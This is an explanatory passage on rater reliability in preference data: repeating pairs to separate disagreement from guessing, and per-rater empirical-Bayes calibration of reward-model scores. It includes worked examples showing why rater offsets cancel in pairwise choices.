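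Showing raters some pairs twice helps distinguish disagreement from carelessness. A rater who agrees with the majority on 30 per cent of pairs but makes the same choice on 95 per cent of repeated pairs has a different taste, while one who scores about 50 per cent on both measures is probably guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to tell a steady rater from a random one, but a measured self-agreement rate of 75 per cent would still have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

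### Correcting how raters use a scale

Raters who give scores can also appear to disagree because they use the scale differently, which is why neighbourhood methods correct for each rater's average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes a similar correction to a reward model's predictions without retraining the model. If $s$ is the reward model's score for a response, the predicted rating from rater $u$ is

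$$\hat{y}_u = a_u + b_u s.$$

The offset $a_u$ describes how generous the rater is, and the slope $b_u$ describes how far apart they place responses whose scores differ. The usual calibration fits one line to all raters. Per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS) fits a line to some of each rater's ratings and then moves it towards the population average.

In its simplest form, this kind of shrinkage replaces a rater's own estimate with

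$$\lambda_u \times \text{own estimate} + (1-\lambda_u) \times \text{population mean}, \qquad \lambda_u = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e_u^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $e_u^2$ is the error variance of the rater's own estimate. Suppose the average offset is 50 and a rater's few scores suggest 70. If the two variances are equal, the corrected offset is 60. With more ratings, the error shrinks and the estimate moves closer to 70.

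PEBS reduced the root-mean-square error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.58 per cent on PRISM and 9.66 per cent on PluriHarms, compared with a pooled calibration.

This doesn't help predict which of two responses the rater prefers. The difference between the predicted ratings is

$$(a_u + b_u s_1) - (a_u + b_u s_2) = b_u\,(s_1 - s_2).$$

A rater's offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and a positive slope changes the size of the difference but not its sign. If the reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1, a rater with an offset of 50 and a slope of 10 should give them 70 and 60, and one with an offset of 20 and a slope of 5 should give them 30 and 25. Both should choose the first response, as the uncorrected model predicted. Held-out accuracy on pairs therefore stays the same unless a fitted slope is zero or negative.

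Because of the same cancellation, a rater's PRISM scores can change without any change in their choices. If a rater scores every response 30 points higher on one day than on another, the ranking of responses shown together stays the same.
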